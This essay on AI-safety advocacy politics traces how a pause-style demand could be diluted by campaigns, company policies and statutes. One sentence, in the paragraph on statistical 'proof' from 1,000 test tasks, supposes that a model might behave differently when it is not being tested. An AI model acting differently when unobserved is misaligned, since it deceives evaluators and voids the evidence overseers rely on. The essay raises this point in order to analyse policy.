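AI risk groups have some choice over the terms on which people join. PauseAI US accepts anyone worried about AI, for whatever reason, who agrees with its proposed solutions. This resembles the antislavery pledges, which committed a candidate to a vote whatever his motives. It works only if "pause" means the same thing to everyone. In the ChinaTalk interview, Leicht points out that someone afraid of losing her job might be satisfied if companies kept AI out of workplaces, even if they went on building better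 models internally. That wouldn't satisfy someone afraid of extinction.

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* instead separates political issues by subject. It argues that AI safety advocates can't avoid politics on matters such as licensing, treaties and control of computing power, but should have no common position on immigration or the Middle East. This seems sensible, although jobs and data centres don't fit neatly into either group. De Simone's wish to stay bipartisan supports a similar approach, since he thinks the climate movement became polarised partly because it ran into other contested issues as it grew.

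A little evidence suggests that campaigners can go public without softening their message. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, reports that the campaign group ControlAI has briefed more than 150 British lawmakers, and that 112 of them have supported its campaign for binding regulation, which openly mentions extinction and superintelligence. The figures are the group's own, and supporting a campaign is much easier for a lawmaker than voting against a large industry. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that politicians will only listen to a milder message.

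Each side also concedes something to the other. Transformer's article on Sanders's bill calls the foundations of the anti-AI coalition shaky, but says populism may be the only way for worries about extinction to get any attention. Leicht still rejects an indefinite pause, but by the summer of 2026 he thought a modest, coordinated slowdown could be good. The two sides now seem to disagree mostly about who could bring about a slowdown.

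The last premise doesn't follow from the others, even if those are all true. A small group can keep its own ideas precise, but it can't stop a senator or a company from using the same words to mean something else.

### One demand on its way into law

Suppose a movement settles on the demand "no training of larger models without independent proof of safety". It is short enough for a placard, and each part of it rules something out. A mass campaign might adopt it first, then a company in its policy, and then a legislature in a statute. Each could weaken a different part of it.

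| Part of the demand | In a mass campaign | In a company policy | In a statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | Becomes "no data centres" | Training goes on, and only the release waits | Covers released models but not internal ones |
| Larger models | Becomes "AI" | Larger than a threshold the company can change | Above a fixed amount of computation |
| Independent | Survives fairly well | Evaluators whom the company chooses | Auditors whom the company chooses from a list |
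| Proof | Becomes "make sure" | Becomes "our tests found no serious problems" | Becomes a report that the company must file |
| Safety | Grows to include jobs, children and electricity bills | Means meeting the company's own policy | Means "safe and effective", with no definition |

The campaign will probably keep its call for a ban but lose the details of what to ban. The most serious change would be from banning the training of larger models to banning new data centres. If Congress banned new data centres, companies could still train larger models in the ones they already have. The ban would also needlessly stop new centres that only run existing models for customers. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* argues that a temporary ban is unlikely to slow AI development much, and that it could even leave people concerned about extinction worse off.

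The company will do roughly the reverse, because its engineers understand the details but its managers dislike the prohibition. The managers can change the policy when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. They can also exploit the word "larger". Suppose the policy requires proof only when a new model is at least 20% larger than the previous one. A company that makes each model 19% larger will have quadrupled their size after eight models without having to prove anything. Comparing each model with the last one that passed an independent test would close this gap, because the second model would already exceed the 20% threshold.

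The statute is harder to change, which helps only if its definitions are good. Leicht thinks a threshold of 10^25 computing operations used to train a model is already as unworkable as a pause at the level of GPT-4. A legislature could let an agency update the threshold, but then the companies will lobby the agency.

The word "proof" causes trouble at every stage because nobody can literally provide it. Suppose evaluators give a model 1,000 test tasks and it does nothing dangerous. At the usual 95% confidence level, they can't rule out a failure rate of about 0.3%. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks a day, it could fail up to about 3,000 times a day. This estimate assumes the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Replacing "proof" with a level of evidence would therefore be a correction rather than a dilution, as long as the law specifies the level.

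A legislature could do more damage by changing what happens when the evidence is unclear. Under the original demand, a developer who can't show that a model is safe has to wait. A statute might instead allow training unless the agency objects within 60 days. The law would still mention independent evaluators and safety, so its supporters might not notice the difference. But if an understaffed agency missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead without having shown that the model was safe.

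The order of the stages matters too. If each stage has a 90% chance of preserving each of the five parts, all five survive all three stages only about 21% of the time. If lawmakers work directly from the movement's text, the chance is 59%. The 90% is invented, and real losses would tend to occur together, but people in the retelling experiments also had an advantage when they could see the original. Lawmakers who start from the companies' existing policies would start without whatever those policies had already lost.

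A movement that wanted to protect its demand could write the legal version first. It might bar companies from starting to train a model more than twice the size of the last one that passed until evaluators chosen by a public agency confirm that the planned safeguards meet a published standard. If the agency hasn't answered, the company would have to wait. The factor of two might be wrong, and experts would have to write the standard. But many people could understand the rule about waiting, and would probably notice if somebody removed it.
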